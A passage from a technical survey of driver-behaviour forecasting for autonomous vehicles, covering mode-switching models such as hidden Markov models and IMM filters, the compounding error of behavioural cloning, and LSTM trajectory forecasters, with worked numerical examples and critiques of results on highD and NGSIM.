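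An observation without drift is evidence for lane keeping. If drivers changing lanes drift in 80% of observations and drivers keeping their lane drift in 20%, such an observation is four times as likely under lane keeping, so it cancels the evidence from one observation with drift.

This calculation assumes that the driver never switches modes. After ten observations without drift, it would take 12 drifts to bring the probability of a lane change above one half. If the driver instead has a 1% chance of switching in either direction between observations, the probability of a lane change before each new observation never falls below 0.01, and three drifts bring it to 0.51.

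### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model generalizes this procedure. It needs a list of modes, a starting probability for each, a table of switching probabilities, and the likelihood of each possible observation in each mode. At every step, the model applies the switching table to the previous mode probabilities, multiplies each result by the likelihood of the new observation in that mode, and rescales the products to sum to one.

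Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, built such a model for highD with three modes: keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. They defined the mode by what the car does within the prediction horizon, so a driver is "changing left" if the car crosses into the left lane in that time. They estimated the probabilities of switching between modes by counting switches in the data, and kept them fixed. The observations are the car's speed and acceleration, along and across the road, and the distances to and relative speeds of up to six neighbouring vehicles.

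The likelihoods were estimated in two ways. One fits a mixture of Gaussians to the observations in each mode. The other trains a classifier made of many small decision trees to give the probability of each mode, then divides that by the mode's frequency in the training data. The mixture did better with the car's own motion alone than with neighbouring cars added, because mixtures are hard to fit to many variables. The tree classifier benefited from the data on neighbouring cars, especially at longer horizons.

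### The interacting multiple model filter

An interacting multiple model (IMM) filter also estimates the car's motion, using one Kalman filter per driving mode. A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by predicting its next position with a motion rule, then correcting the prediction towards the noisy measurement.

1. For each mode, it blends the latest estimates from all the filters, weighted by how likely the driver was to be in each mode and then switch to this one.
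2. It moves each blended estimate forward with that mode's motion rule.
3. It corrects each prediction using the measured position.
4. It raises the probability of the modes that predicted the measurement well and rescales.

The factor of four in the Bayes example could arise as follows. Suppose the lane-keeping filter predicts no sideways movement over half a second and the lane-change filter predicts 0.30 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. If the car moves 0.25 m sideways, that movement is 3.8 times as likely under the lane-change filter as under the lane-keeping filter.

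The motion rules are usually simple. *Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (2019) uses constant velocity for straight driving and a sine-shaped path for a lane change. *iMHS* (2021) uses only two lateral modes, one that keeps the car's lateral position constant and one that keeps its lateral speed constant. These were enough to identify the lane changes of an NGSIM car that changed lanes four times in about 500 m.

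*Probabilistic Framework for Behavior Characterization of Traffic Participants Enabling Long Term Prediction* (Gill, 2019) compared an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter with a bank of filters that never exchange estimates, and the IMM filter did better. The test on real traffic used a single recorded trajectory.

### Hybrid automata and the conditions for switching

In a hybrid automaton, each switch between modes has a condition, called a guard, such as a gap of more than 20 m in the next lane. If the guards are strict, the same situation always produces the same switch, which is too rigid to describe human drivers.

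*Modelling Human Control Behaviour with Context-Dependent Markov-Switching Multiple Models* (Murray-Smith, 1998) describes a model in which the chance of switching depends on the current situation. Its parameters determine whether it switches almost at random or almost by strict rule. The test task was keeping a simulated helicopter at a changing pitch angle. The model learned three control rules and when to switch between them, with gentle corrections for small errors and strong ones for large errors. Using one model for each of four people, the method identified who was at the controls in 10 of 12 new runs.

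| Model | Motion within a mode | What governs a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | None required; each mode has its typical observations | A chance per step, usually fixed |
| IMM filter | One motion rule and Kalman filter per mode | A chance per step, usually fixed |
| Context-dependent version of either | The same | A chance that varies with the traffic or the car's motion |
| Hybrid automaton | One formula per mode | A condition on the situation, an event or the time elapsed |

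A fixed chance of switching modes is a problem over several seconds, because the forecaster has no new observations to correct it. If the model gives a driver a 1% chance of starting a lane change in each tenth of a second, it predicts a 39% chance of a start within five seconds, whether the next lane is empty or has a truck in it.

A fixed chance of switching also gives modes unrealistic durations. If a lane change has a 2.5% chance of ending at each 0.1-second step, it lasts four seconds on average, but 22% of lane changes end within one second.

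### What traffic information adds

A model can set its switching chances using very little information. *Path Assignment Techniques For Vehicle Tracking* (2017) starts from a small default chance of moving to a neighbouring lane and raises it on one side and lowers it on the other according to the car's sideways speed or its indicator.

*DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) uses a neural network to adjust an IMM filter based on the gaps and relative speeds of surrounding cars. The network can change the filter's switching probabilities and likelihoods, but the filter still calculates the final mode probabilities. Byun and Kong trained the model on 43 highD recordings and tested it on 12 others, at one, two and three seconds before the car crossed the lane line. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each mode and then averages over the modes. A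 perfect score is 1.

| Version of the filter | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed switching and likelihoods | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Network adjusts switching only | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Network adjusts likelihoods only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Network adjusts both | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The increase from 0.51 to 0.94 probably overstates the value of traffic information. A car's sideways movement should be easy to see one second before it crosses the line, so the filter that scored 0.53 at that point was probably poorly tuned. The hidden Markov model of Kılınç and colleagues also has fixed switching probabilities, and it scored 0.91 at a four-second horizon using only the car's own motion. The two tests select their cases differently, but the gap between their scores is large.

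The table also shows that, when a model recognises a manoeuvre from fresh observations, traffic information helps about as much through the likelihoods as through the switching chances. After the last observation, the model can use traffic information only through the switching chances.

Byun and Kong's limits also allow the network to multiply a switching weight by up to 90 before rescaling. With corrections this large, the network could be doing most of the recognition itself, which weakens their argument that the filter keeps the result interpretable. The network also receives an indicator of the test horizon, but an autonomous vehicle would not know how many seconds remain before a lane change.

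### Warning time and false alarms

Recognising a lane change early lets a planner brake gently. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car in the next lane, 15 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, will cross into its lane in two seconds. If the vehicle starts braking now, a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² is enough to match the car's speed before the gap falls to 2 m. If it waits until the car crosses, the gap will be 5 m and it will need 4.2 m/s².

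If the other car stays in its lane, braking at 1 m/s² for two seconds needlessly slows the vehicle by 2 m/s, and the drivers behind may have to slow as well. The planner therefore has to choose how much evidence to wait for before braking.

In the Bayes example, 10 of 100 drivers are changing lanes. Of those 10, 6.4 show two drifts in a row, as do 3.6 of the 90 who are staying, so more than a third of the alarms are false. Waiting for a third drift cuts the false alarms to 0.7, but it takes longer and detects only 5.1 of the 10 lane changes.

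Kılınç and colleagues measured how early and how steadily their hidden Markov model recognises lane changes. With the decision-tree likelihoods, its accuracy was 99.5% at a one-second horizon, 95.2% at four seconds and 89.2% at six. At similar accuracy, its predictions changed about a third less often than those of a classifier that takes the last ten frames as a single input. For lead times up to about three seconds, it also recognised more lane changes early and kept the correct prediction until the crossing.

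These accuracies come from test sets in which lane changes are as common as lane keeping. In a similarly balanced test at four seconds, the model caught 94% of left changes and 91% of right changes and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of lane-keeping cases, so nearly all its alarms were correct. Lane changes are much rarer on real roads. If 2% of moments fall in the four seconds before a lane change, the same error rates give about 18 correct alarms and 17 false ones in every 1,000 moments.

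The predicted probabilities have the same problem, because the model starts each 0.4-second window by giving each of the three modes a probability of one third. That suits a balanced test but is far too high for lane changes in ordinary traffic. In the Bayes example, three drifts raise the probability only to 0.57 if it starts at 0.02 instead of 0.10. Kılınç and colleagues cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.056 to 0.022 with a correction fitted after training, but they measured this on balanced data as well.

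The method also produces false confidence by treating successive observations as independent once the mode is known. highD has 25 frames per second, so a brief wobble appears in several frames and counts several times. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately.

### Asking drivers which mode they are in

In *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy, 2015), drivers labeled their own modes. Most studies instead label a lane change by when the car crosses the line, which leaves out the driver's decision. Five people each drove a motion simulator on a two-lane, one-way road for two one-hour sessions and made about 200 lane changes. They pressed a button when they began preparing to change lanes and a paddle when they began the change, which gave three modes: keeping the lane, preparing to change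 and changing.

The drivers' positions support treating preparation as a separate mode. While keeping their lane, they stayed near the centre and edged away from other traffic, but while preparing to change lanes, they moved towards the lane they wanted. On average, they reported preparing 2.66 seconds before the car left its lane and making the change 1.52 seconds before. Because these are the times when the drivers' intentions formed, a model could get at most this much warning from recognising the modes.

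Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy then trained classifiers to recognise a driver's mode from the distances, relative speeds and headings of cars within 50 m, without using steering or pedal data. For one driver, the three classifiers were 87.2% to 89.5% accurate on test data. Accuracy varied widely between drivers, and a single model for all five performed extremely poorly. This is a serious problem for an autonomous vehicle, which may have only a few seconds to observe an unfamiliar driver.

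They also assumed that only surrounding traffic causes a switch, so a driver alone on the road never changes lanes. That works on their simulated road, but real drivers also move over to reach an exit.

### MOHA, a hybrid automaton for car following

*MOHA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) learns a hybrid automaton from the NGSIM recordings. It turns the recordings into short strings of events, then learns which events follow one another and after how long.

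1. Group the combinations of speed, gap and closing speed into a small set of typical situations, each with a letter.
2. Write each recording as a string of letters, with the time between changes. In a simplified example that uses only speed, 275 measurements become five letters.
3. Build a tree of all the strings, then merge branches that continue in similar ways. Where the time spent in a situation affects what comes next, split the transition into a short and a long version.
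4. Group states that often occur together into modes, such as steady following at short, medium or long distance.
5. Fit a separate car-following formula to the data in each mode, either the IDM or a simpler linear one.

The time limits address unrealistic durations. In one part of the learned automaton, where a driver who has been slowing down starts to catch up with the leader again, drivers who slowed for up to 3.7 seconds take one route and those who slowed for longer take another.

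Lin and colleagues fitted MOHA on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted acceleration better than a single formula for all situations, and better than two methods that group the data without an automaton. However, that test reset the car to its recorded state at every step, so errors could not build up. In a second test, the simulated car ran without resets behind a leader that followed its recorded path. MOHA had a lower speed error than a standard cruise controller, which is a weak baseline for forecasting. Neither test covered the harder problem of forecasting the leader as well.

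### A switching model against a recurrent network

*Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models* (Pool, Kooij and Gavrila, 2021) compared a hand-built switching model with a recurrent network on equal terms, though for cyclists rather than drivers. It used 51 recordings of a cyclist approaching an intersection ahead of a moving car. The cyclist was told to turn left or go straight, with or without raising an arm.

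The switching model has one motion rule for riding straight and one for turning. The chance of switching between them depends on the distance to the intersection, whether the cyclist has raised an arm, and how soon the car would overtake. The recurrent network received the same three cues, and Pool and colleagues tuned both models with the same training method. The tuning cut the switching model's error on turns from 64 cm to 39 cm.

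They trained both models only on the 35 recordings with ordinary combinations of cues. The other 16 had unusual combinations, such as a cyclist turning without signalling just as the car was about to overtake. The table gives the results for predictions one second ahead. Log-likelihood is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

| | Switching model | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
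| Error when riding straight | 23 cm | 31 cm |
| Error when turning | 39 cm | 34 cm |
| Log-likelihood, ordinary cases | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| Log-likelihood, unusual cases | −1.14 | −11.48 |

The network and the switching model both had an average error of 33 cm over all the ordinary cases. The network gave better probabilities in these cases, partly because it detected signs of a turn more than half a second before it began. The switching model spread its forecast more widely because it had a single rule to cover turns of different sharpness.

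In the unusual cases, the network did far worse. It had learned the usual link between the cues and the turn so strongly that it assigned very little probability to what the cyclist actually did. The switching model's vaguer forecasts were much safer. The comparison used only 51 recordings of staged behaviour and a one-second horizon, so it is weak evidence of how either method would forecast drivers several seconds ahead.

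### Choosing the modes

The modeler has to decide how many modes to use, and there is no clear right answer. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy got promising results with six modes, using separate sets for the left and right lanes, but kept three for simplicity. In MOHA, the user sets a threshold that determines how many modes emerge. Lin and colleagues also tried a separate formula for every state, 34 in one dataset. This was about as accurate as MOHA, but they warn that so many formulas leave too little data to fit each one. Neural versions jointly learn the modes and when to switch between them.

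### Simple motion within a mode

A mode's motion rule can only extrapolate the motion that the mode describes. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) gives the example of a car approaching the autonomous vehicle from ahead that is about to slow down. Before the car brakes, an IMM filter gives most of the weight to constant velocity, so it forecasts that the car will come dangerously close. Once the car slows, the filter shifts weight to constant acceleration and corrects the forecast. The filter recognises braking well but does not predict it in advance, unless the probabilities of switching between modes reflect the reason for braking.

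### Mode sequences that multiply

A forecast several seconds long also has to allow for several switches. With three modes and ten steps per second, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible mode sequences in five seconds. If the mode can change only once per second, there are still 243.

The usual solution is to merge the sequences after each step. Pool and colleagues combine the sequences that end in the same mode into one bell curve with their overall average and spread. This keeps the calculation small but loses the timing of the switches. After five seconds, some drivers who are changing lanes will have started early and be almost in the next lane, while others will have barely moved. A single bell curve puts its peak between the lanes, where few of those cars will be. Keeping only the most probable sequences avoids this but drops the unlikely ones, which may include a sudden cut-in.

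## Behavioural cloning and how small errors grow

Behavioural cloning treats driving as a regression problem. Each moment of a recording is one example, with the traffic situation as the input and the driver's next action as the output, and a learning algorithm fits a driver policy to the examples. Unlike a mode-switching model, it does not need someone to decide how many modes there are and what motion each one allows.

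The idea is old. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, mention ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that turned camera images and rangefinder readings into steering commands. Their own cloned policies take 51 numbers as input. These include the car's speed, size, position and heading in its lane, and the distance and closing speed of whatever lies along 20 beams spread around the car. The network outputs a bell curve for the acceleration and another for the turning rate. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions, so for a recorded action a, a predicted mean μ and a predicted standard deviation σ, the network minimizes

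(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second stops the spread from growing without limit. If σ is constant, this is ordinary least squares.

### From one action to a five-second forecast

A cloned policy gives only the next action, typically for the next tenth of a second. A longer forecast requires a rollout:

1. Feed the current situation to the policy and take an action, either the mean or a random draw from the bell curve.
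2. Move the simulated car forward by one time step with the equations of motion.
3. Move the neighbouring cars too, with the same policy or a simpler assumption.
4. Recalculate the policy's inputs from the new positions, and go back to step 1.

At ten steps a second, a five-second forecast takes 50 passes. Because the draws are random, repeating the process can produce several different forecasts for one driver.

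During training, every input comes from a recording. In a rollout, every input after the first comes from the policy's own earlier output.

### Why the error can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this mismatch can make the total error grow quadratically with the number of steps. Suppose a rollout has T steps and each wrong step adds 1 to the total error. In situations like the recorded ones, the policy picks a different action from the driver with probability e at each step.

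1. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e.
2. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation that the recordings do not contain. In the worst case, the policy is wrong at every step that remains, which costs T − t + 1.
3. Adding up over all the steps gives at most e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2.
4. This never exceeds eT².

For T = 50 and a mistake rate of 1%, the sum in the third step is 12.75 wrong steps. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the policy would average half a wrong step. Doubling the horizon to ten seconds roughly quadruples the sum, to 50.5.

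Errors do grow this way in some problems, though the worst case can be far from the typical one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the model has a 1% error rate when given the correct previous item, but must use its own predictions instead, the paper's formula gives 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps.

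### A car that drifts towards the shoulder

Suppose a cloned policy is driving a car at 25 m/s in the outermost lane and turns it towards the shoulder by an extra 0.2 degrees per second. After one step of a tenth of a second, the car is 0.4 mm out of place, an error too small to show up in a one-step test. If the bias continues, the car is 4 cm off after one second, 39 cm after three and 1.09 m after five. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.7 m wide, has 95 cm to spare on each side, so after five seconds its wheels are over the line.

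A human driver would have steered back long before reaching the shoulder. The policy does so only if it learned how from the recordings, and few of them show a car sliding onto the shoulder and being brought back, so its output there is an extrapolation. The steering bias may get worse and take the car to positions that no recorded driver occupied. Kuefler and colleagues describe this feedback as the usual way cloned highway policies end up off the road.

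In a middle lane, a policy that has drifted a metre from the centre may instead complete a lane change the driver never intended, because most recorded cars that far from the centre of their lane are probably changing lanes.

### When the growth is slower

If a driver could take over after one wrong action and quickly return to normal, each mistake would add only a limited amount of error. Ross and colleagues call the largest such amount u, and show that the total error over T steps is then at most uTe, where e is the mistake rate. If recovery takes five steps, a 1% mistake rate over 50 steps leads to at most 2.5 wrong steps.

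But e in this result is the mistake rate in situations the policy creates, and cloning keeps mistakes rare only in situations the drivers created. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from Ross and colleagues, addresses this by letting the policy drive, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the training data and training again. Ross and colleagues used it to teach a policy to steer in a racing game. The method is hard to apply to forecasting because nobody can ask the drivers in recorded traffic data, such as those filmed on a Californian freeway in 2005, what they would have done in a slightly different position.

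Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, summarize a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a longer horizon need not hurt a cloned policy trained with log loss, the NLL of the recorded actions. The bound eT² is quadratic in T only if e stays fixed. If one policy applies at every step, a recording twice as long contains twice as many examples of it, and e can fall in proportion to 1/T. The bound then grows only in proportion to T, as does the largest possible cost.

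This requires a network that can represent the driver's true policy and that matches the driver's action probabilities very closely. Such a close match is realistic when the actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves. Driving data also contains less information than the argument assumes, because moments a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

### Steering and braking are continuous

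Ross and Bagnell count any difference between the policy's action and the driver's as a mistake, even braking at 2.01 m/s² instead of 2.00 m/s². A policy with continuous outputs is therefore wrong at almost every step. With e = 1 and T = 50, the bound is 2,500 wrong steps, but only 50 are possible, so it is uninformative.

For continuous actions, the total error depends mainly on whether existing errors shrink or grow. The table shows this total for a policy that adds a new 1 cm error at every step, always in the same direction.

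| Effect of each step on the existing error | After 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 6.5 cm | 9.6 cm | 9.9 cm |
| Stays the same | 10 cm | 30 cm | 50 cm |
| Grows by 10% | 16 cm | 1.6 m | 11.6 m |

The applicable row depends on how the policy's action changes when the car is slightly out of place. Recordings of cars that all keep to the same narrow path give little evidence of how drivers respond when they are to either side of it. A policy that steers back towards the path and one that steers away from it can therefore fit such recordings equally well.

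Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system settles down by itself. They construct pairs of systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. A policy that copies the expert well and stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. If a policy is smooth and has either no randomness or the same amount everywhere, its error in a rollout can then be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data.

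The proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. That assumption is too pessimistic for a single car, since engineers can model the mechanics well. It fits the rest of the traffic better, because nobody has an exact formula for how the driver behind will react. The proof also uses experts who always do the same thing in the same situation, whereas human drivers vary. It therefore shows what can go wrong in cloning drivers, but not how often it does.

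### What more data can and can't fix

More data reduces the error on the recorded situations, but the remaining error still grows during the rollout. In the last row of the table, an initial error grows by a factor of 117 in five seconds. If the one-step error falls with the square root of the amount of data, a common rule of thumb, cancelling that growth would require nearly 14,000 times as much data. Each extra second of horizon would multiply the data required by almost seven.

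The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning limits the growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert corrects deviations. For driving, this suggests that a thousand hours of cars wandering in their lanes, braking late and recovering could be more useful than many thousands of hours of steady cruising.

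A different kind of policy can help too. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by repeatedly refining random noise. Over 30 steps, it accumulated less error than ordinary least-squares cloning, whose error was large. Action chunking, in which the policy predicts four or eight actions at once and carries them out without new observations, reduced the error further. Chunking helps because the policy reacts to its own mistakes less often. But taking no action eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable by itself. The constant-speed forecast did well on highD for a similar reason.

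### Copying the last action

A second fault of cloning is that a network given the driver's previous action may learn to repeat it. The action a tenth of a second ago predicts the current one very well, so repeating it scores well on a one-step test.

Suppose a driver cruises for 20 seconds, apart from two seconds of braking at 3 m/s². The recording has 200 steps, and the action changes at only two of them, when the braking starts and when it ends. A network that repeats the last action is wrong by 3 m/s² at those two steps and right at the other 198, for an RMSE of 0.3 m/s². A second network that uses the motion of the car ahead, and is off by 0.4 m/s² at every step, has a worse RMSE of 0.4 m/s².

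The first network has the better one-step score but misses the braking, the event a planner most needs to know about. In a rollout that starts just before the braking, it forecasts constant speed, and five seconds later its forecast is 24 m too far forward. The second network's forecast is off by about 5 m even if its errors all point the same way, and by less than a metre if they are independent.

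Kuefler and colleagues ran into this problem when their policies relied on the previous action at the expense of the other inputs. They tried replacing the previous action with random noise early in training, but including it still made the policies worse, so they left it out. Leaving it out may not fully solve the problem when a network sees several past positions, because the network can calculate the last acceleration from them.

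Repeating the last action is also hard to beat over short steps. In *A Comparative Study of Data-Driven Human Driver Lateral Control Models*, Okamoto and Tsiotras had a driver with eight years of experience steer round a two-kilometre circuit in a simulator at a fixed 50 km/h, then predicted the steering torque 0.2 seconds ahead from the past second of driving. Only a small neural network was consistently better than repeating the last torque. Gaussian process regression, which predicts from the most similar training examples, did no better, and Gaussian mixture regression did worse.

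But when a mathematical driver model steered instead of a human, Gaussian process regression had about a third of the error of repetition. Okamoto and Tsiotras attribute the difference between the two cases to human inconsistency. They expect repetition to fall behind over longer horizons, but they tested only the next step.

### How cloned policies compare at longer horizons

*Comparison of parametric and non-parametric approaches for vehicle speed prediction* (Lefèvre, Sun and colleagues, 2014) tested hand-written formulas against learned models at predicting a car's own future speed in real highway driving. The formulas included the IDM, and the learned models included a neural network and a mixture of bell curves. The ranking changed strongly with the horizon. Okamoto and Tsiotras report that simple formulas were good enough for short horizons and learned models did better over long ones.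 Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that all of these models had parameters fitted offline.

Learned models can do better than formulas here at long horizons, where the theory predicts trouble for them, because speed on a highway is an easy case. A car that follows its leader can only get closer or fall back, recordings cover most of the combinations of speed and gap, and a driver who gets too close slows down, which shrinks the error. Kuefler and colleagues say that cloning has succeeded at car following because the data can cover its situations. For general driving, where the car can also leave its lane, they cite the same comparison by Lefèvre and colleagues as evidence that cloned forecasts stay accurate for only a few seconds. A learned model can be better than a formula at a long horizon and still be too inaccurate for a planner. In Kuefler and colleagues' own highway test, cloning gave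 the best forecasts up to about two seconds, and then its errors accumulated.

They also report that the mixture model had worked well as part of a controller in road tests. A controller has an easier task than a forecaster, because its sensors keep supplying the true positions of the other cars. A forecaster has to predict those positions too, and a mistake about one car changes the inputs for the rest. If each car's policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake per step, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in five seconds (50 steps) is 5% for a single car and 63% for a scene with 20 cars.

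## Recurrent networks that forecast whole trajectories

A trajectory forecaster reads a few seconds of recorded motion and outputs every position for the next few seconds. Training penalizes the error at each position, so it penalizes a path that drifts away over five seconds. Behavioural cloning does not penalize this drift because it trains a policy on one action at a time. Many of the first neural networks to forecast whole vehicle trajectories were recurrent.

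### How the memory works

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, using the previous hidden state and the latest observation. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can read histories of different lengths.

In the simplest recurrent network, each step overwrites the hidden state, so information from three seconds ago tends to fade. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second list of numbers, called the cell, and controls it with gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the latest observation and the previous hidden state.

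new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate

new hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell)

The candidate is new information computed from the observation and the previous hidden state. If a cell value is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the candidate is −1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.52. If nothing new is added, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 21% of the value after 15 steps, or three seconds at five steps per second. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves 86%. Training sets the weights used to compute the gates, and so determines what the network keeps.

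### Encoder and decoder

*Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) uses one LSTM to encode past motion and another to predict future motion.

1. Put the origin at the vehicle to be forecast, with one axis along the freeway.
2. Five times a second over the past three seconds, feed the encoder 14 numbers: the positions of the vehicle and six neighbours.
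3. Take the encoder's final hidden state, a list of 128 numbers, as a summary of the scene.
4. Run the decoder from that summary for 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step it outputs five numbers, which describe a two-dimensional bell curve over the vehicle's position.

Training maximizes the probability density that these bell curves give to the recorded path. The decoder never reads its own predicted positions, so it runs the same calculation in training and in use. This removes one cause of the compounding error that affects cloned policies. But the decoder does not forecast the neighbours, so it cannot respond if its forecast implies that another driver will have to brake.

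Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues forecast one step at a time in *Learning Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Driver Behavior Models from Urban Scenarios*. They argue that learning complete paths for several interacting vehicles takes a complex network and a lot of data. Their network outputs one action for a given route, and the vehicles respond to each other as the whole scene is simulated forward.

In a highway comparison by Lenz and colleagues, a network without memory beat recurrent ones at one-step prediction. One possible reason is that the input included every vehicle's speed, which already provides much of what a short history would add. Deo and Trivedi's encoder receives only positions, so it needs at least two frames to work out a speed.

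### The danger of a single averaged path

A network that outputs one path and minimizes squared error learns the average of what drivers did in similar situations. If half of them stay in their lane and half move to the next one, 3.7 m away, the average path ends 1.85 m to the side, on the lane line. A planner cannot determine from this forecast which lane will be free.

The same thing happens along the road. Deo and Trivedi give the example of a driver closing on a slower car, who may either brake or speed up and overtake. The average of the two is to stay in the lane without slowing down. If the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s, a driver following this average path would be 5 m behind the other car after five seconds and hit it one second later.

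Forecasting a spread around the average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the final positions of each group in the lane-change example have a standard deviation of about 0.3 m around the group's lane centre. The best single bell curve is centred on the lane line with a standard deviation of 1.87 m, and its NLL is 2.05. Two narrow curves, one per lane with equal weights, have an NLL of 0.91. As in the overtaking case, the averaged path still has a lower RMSE than a path that ends in a single lane.

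### Mixture outputs

A mixture output is a weighted sum of several bell curves, with weights that add up to one. Leung, Schmerling and Pavone used a mixture output in *Distributional Prediction of Human Driving Behaviours using Mixture Density Networks* to predict a driver's current steering and acceleration from one second of history. Five bell curves over these two quantities take 25 numbers: five weights, ten means and ten standard deviations.

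Most driving is straight and steady, so Leung and colleagues gave unusual moments more weight in training. The weight is 1 + |acceleration| + 1.5 × |steering|, with both measured in standard deviations. A moment with steering at 2 and acceleration at 1 counts five times as much as a moment with both at 0. They expect this to have little effect on predictions of ordinary driving, but it also raises the probabilities the network gives to unusual actions. If 2% of the moments in some situation have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the unusual action a probability of about 9%.

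The curves in such a mixture need not correspond to particular manoeuvres. *Naturalistic Driver Intention and Path Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) therefore adds a clustering step that groups the network's output into possible paths. Deo and Trivedi instead assign one part of the mixture to each of their six manoeuvres.

P(path | history) = sum over manoeuvres of P(manoeuvre | history) × P(path | manoeuvre, history)

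A classifier supplies the first factor, the probability of each manoeuvre. The decoder supplies the second, the path given the manoeuvre, by running once per manoeuvre with that manoeuvre's label added to the summary. Each recording shows only one manoeuvre, so the training loss uses only the path and probability that the network predicted for that manoeuvre.

Deo and Trivedi obtain the six probabilities by multiplying a sideways probability by a lengthwise one. This assumes that the two choices are independent once the history is known, but in their own example they are not. If half the drivers closing on a slower car brake in their lane and half overtake without braking, multiplying gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including staying in the lane without braking, the same dangerous path that the average produced.

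### Results on NGSIM

The first recurrent driver models predicted accelerations. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks for Probabilistic Modeling of Driver Behavior*, trained LSTMs to output a probability distribution over a following driver's acceleration, then used them to simulate ten seconds of driving. The networks generally matched or beat the baselines, which Morton and colleagues attributed to their ability to detect recent trends in the driver's own motion. Jones and Han, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Vehicle Acceleration and State Propagation With Long Short-Term Memory*, also sampled accelerations from an LSTM and calculated the car's later states from them.

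Deo and Trivedi predicted complete paths instead of accelerations. The table combines the NGSIM results of their manoeuvre LSTM and their convolutional social pooling network. It shows the RMSE in metres, based only on the most probable manoeuvre for models with several.

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 4.78 | 6.68 |
| LSTM, own history only | 0.68 | 1.65 | 2.91 | 4.46 | 6.27 |
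| Manoeuvre LSTM, six neighbours | 0.58 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 3.24 | 4.66 |
| Social pooling, fully connected | 0.65 | 1.31 | 2.16 | 3.25 | 4.55 |
| Social pooling, convolutional | 0.61 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| Convolutional pooling with manoeuvres | 0.62 | 1.29 | 2.13 | 3.20 | 4.52 |

At five seconds, an LSTM given only the vehicle's own history has just a 6% lower error than a constant-velocity model. Adding the neighbouring vehicles through fully connected pooling cuts the error by a further 27%. In one of Deo and Trivedi's examples, the car ahead has begun to slow but the car being forecast has not. The network predicts that the following car will brake, which a model that extrapolates that car's own motion would miss.

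Social pooling gives the network the neighbours' histories in a fixed layout. One encoder reads each car's history separately, and the network places the results in a grid of 3 lanes by 13 rows, centred on the car being forecast. Each row is 15 feet long, about the length of a car. A fully connected layer learns separate weights for every cell, so what it learns about a car two rows ahead does not carry over to a car three rows ahead. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the grid, so what it learns in one position also applies in others.

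Deo and Trivedi trained a fully connected and a convolutional version of their model on scenes where cars in the same lane occupied only even-numbered grid cells, then tested them on scenes with only odd-numbered cells. The fully connected version became almost as inaccurate as an LSTM that ignored neighbouring cars, while the convolutional version lost much less accuracy.

Adding manoeuvres to the convolutional network raised its RMSE at five seconds from 4.37 m to 4.52 m but lowered its NLL from 4.51 to 4.22. The lane-change example shows the same pattern. Deo and Trivedi suggest that misclassified manoeuvres account for part of the higher RMSE. When they gave the earlier manoeuvre LSTM the true manoeuvre, its error fell considerably. Much of that model's error therefore came from not knowing what the driver was about to do.

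The NLL figures are harder to interpret. The convolutional network without manoeuvres scores 4.51, slightly worse than the 4.44 of Mercat and colleagues' constant-velocity model. If the spread of each forecast matched its errors, the network's much lower RMSE should have made its NLL about 0.85 lower than the constant-velocity model's. Either the network's stated spreads were poor or the two NLL calculations differ, as the constant-velocity baselines already suggested.

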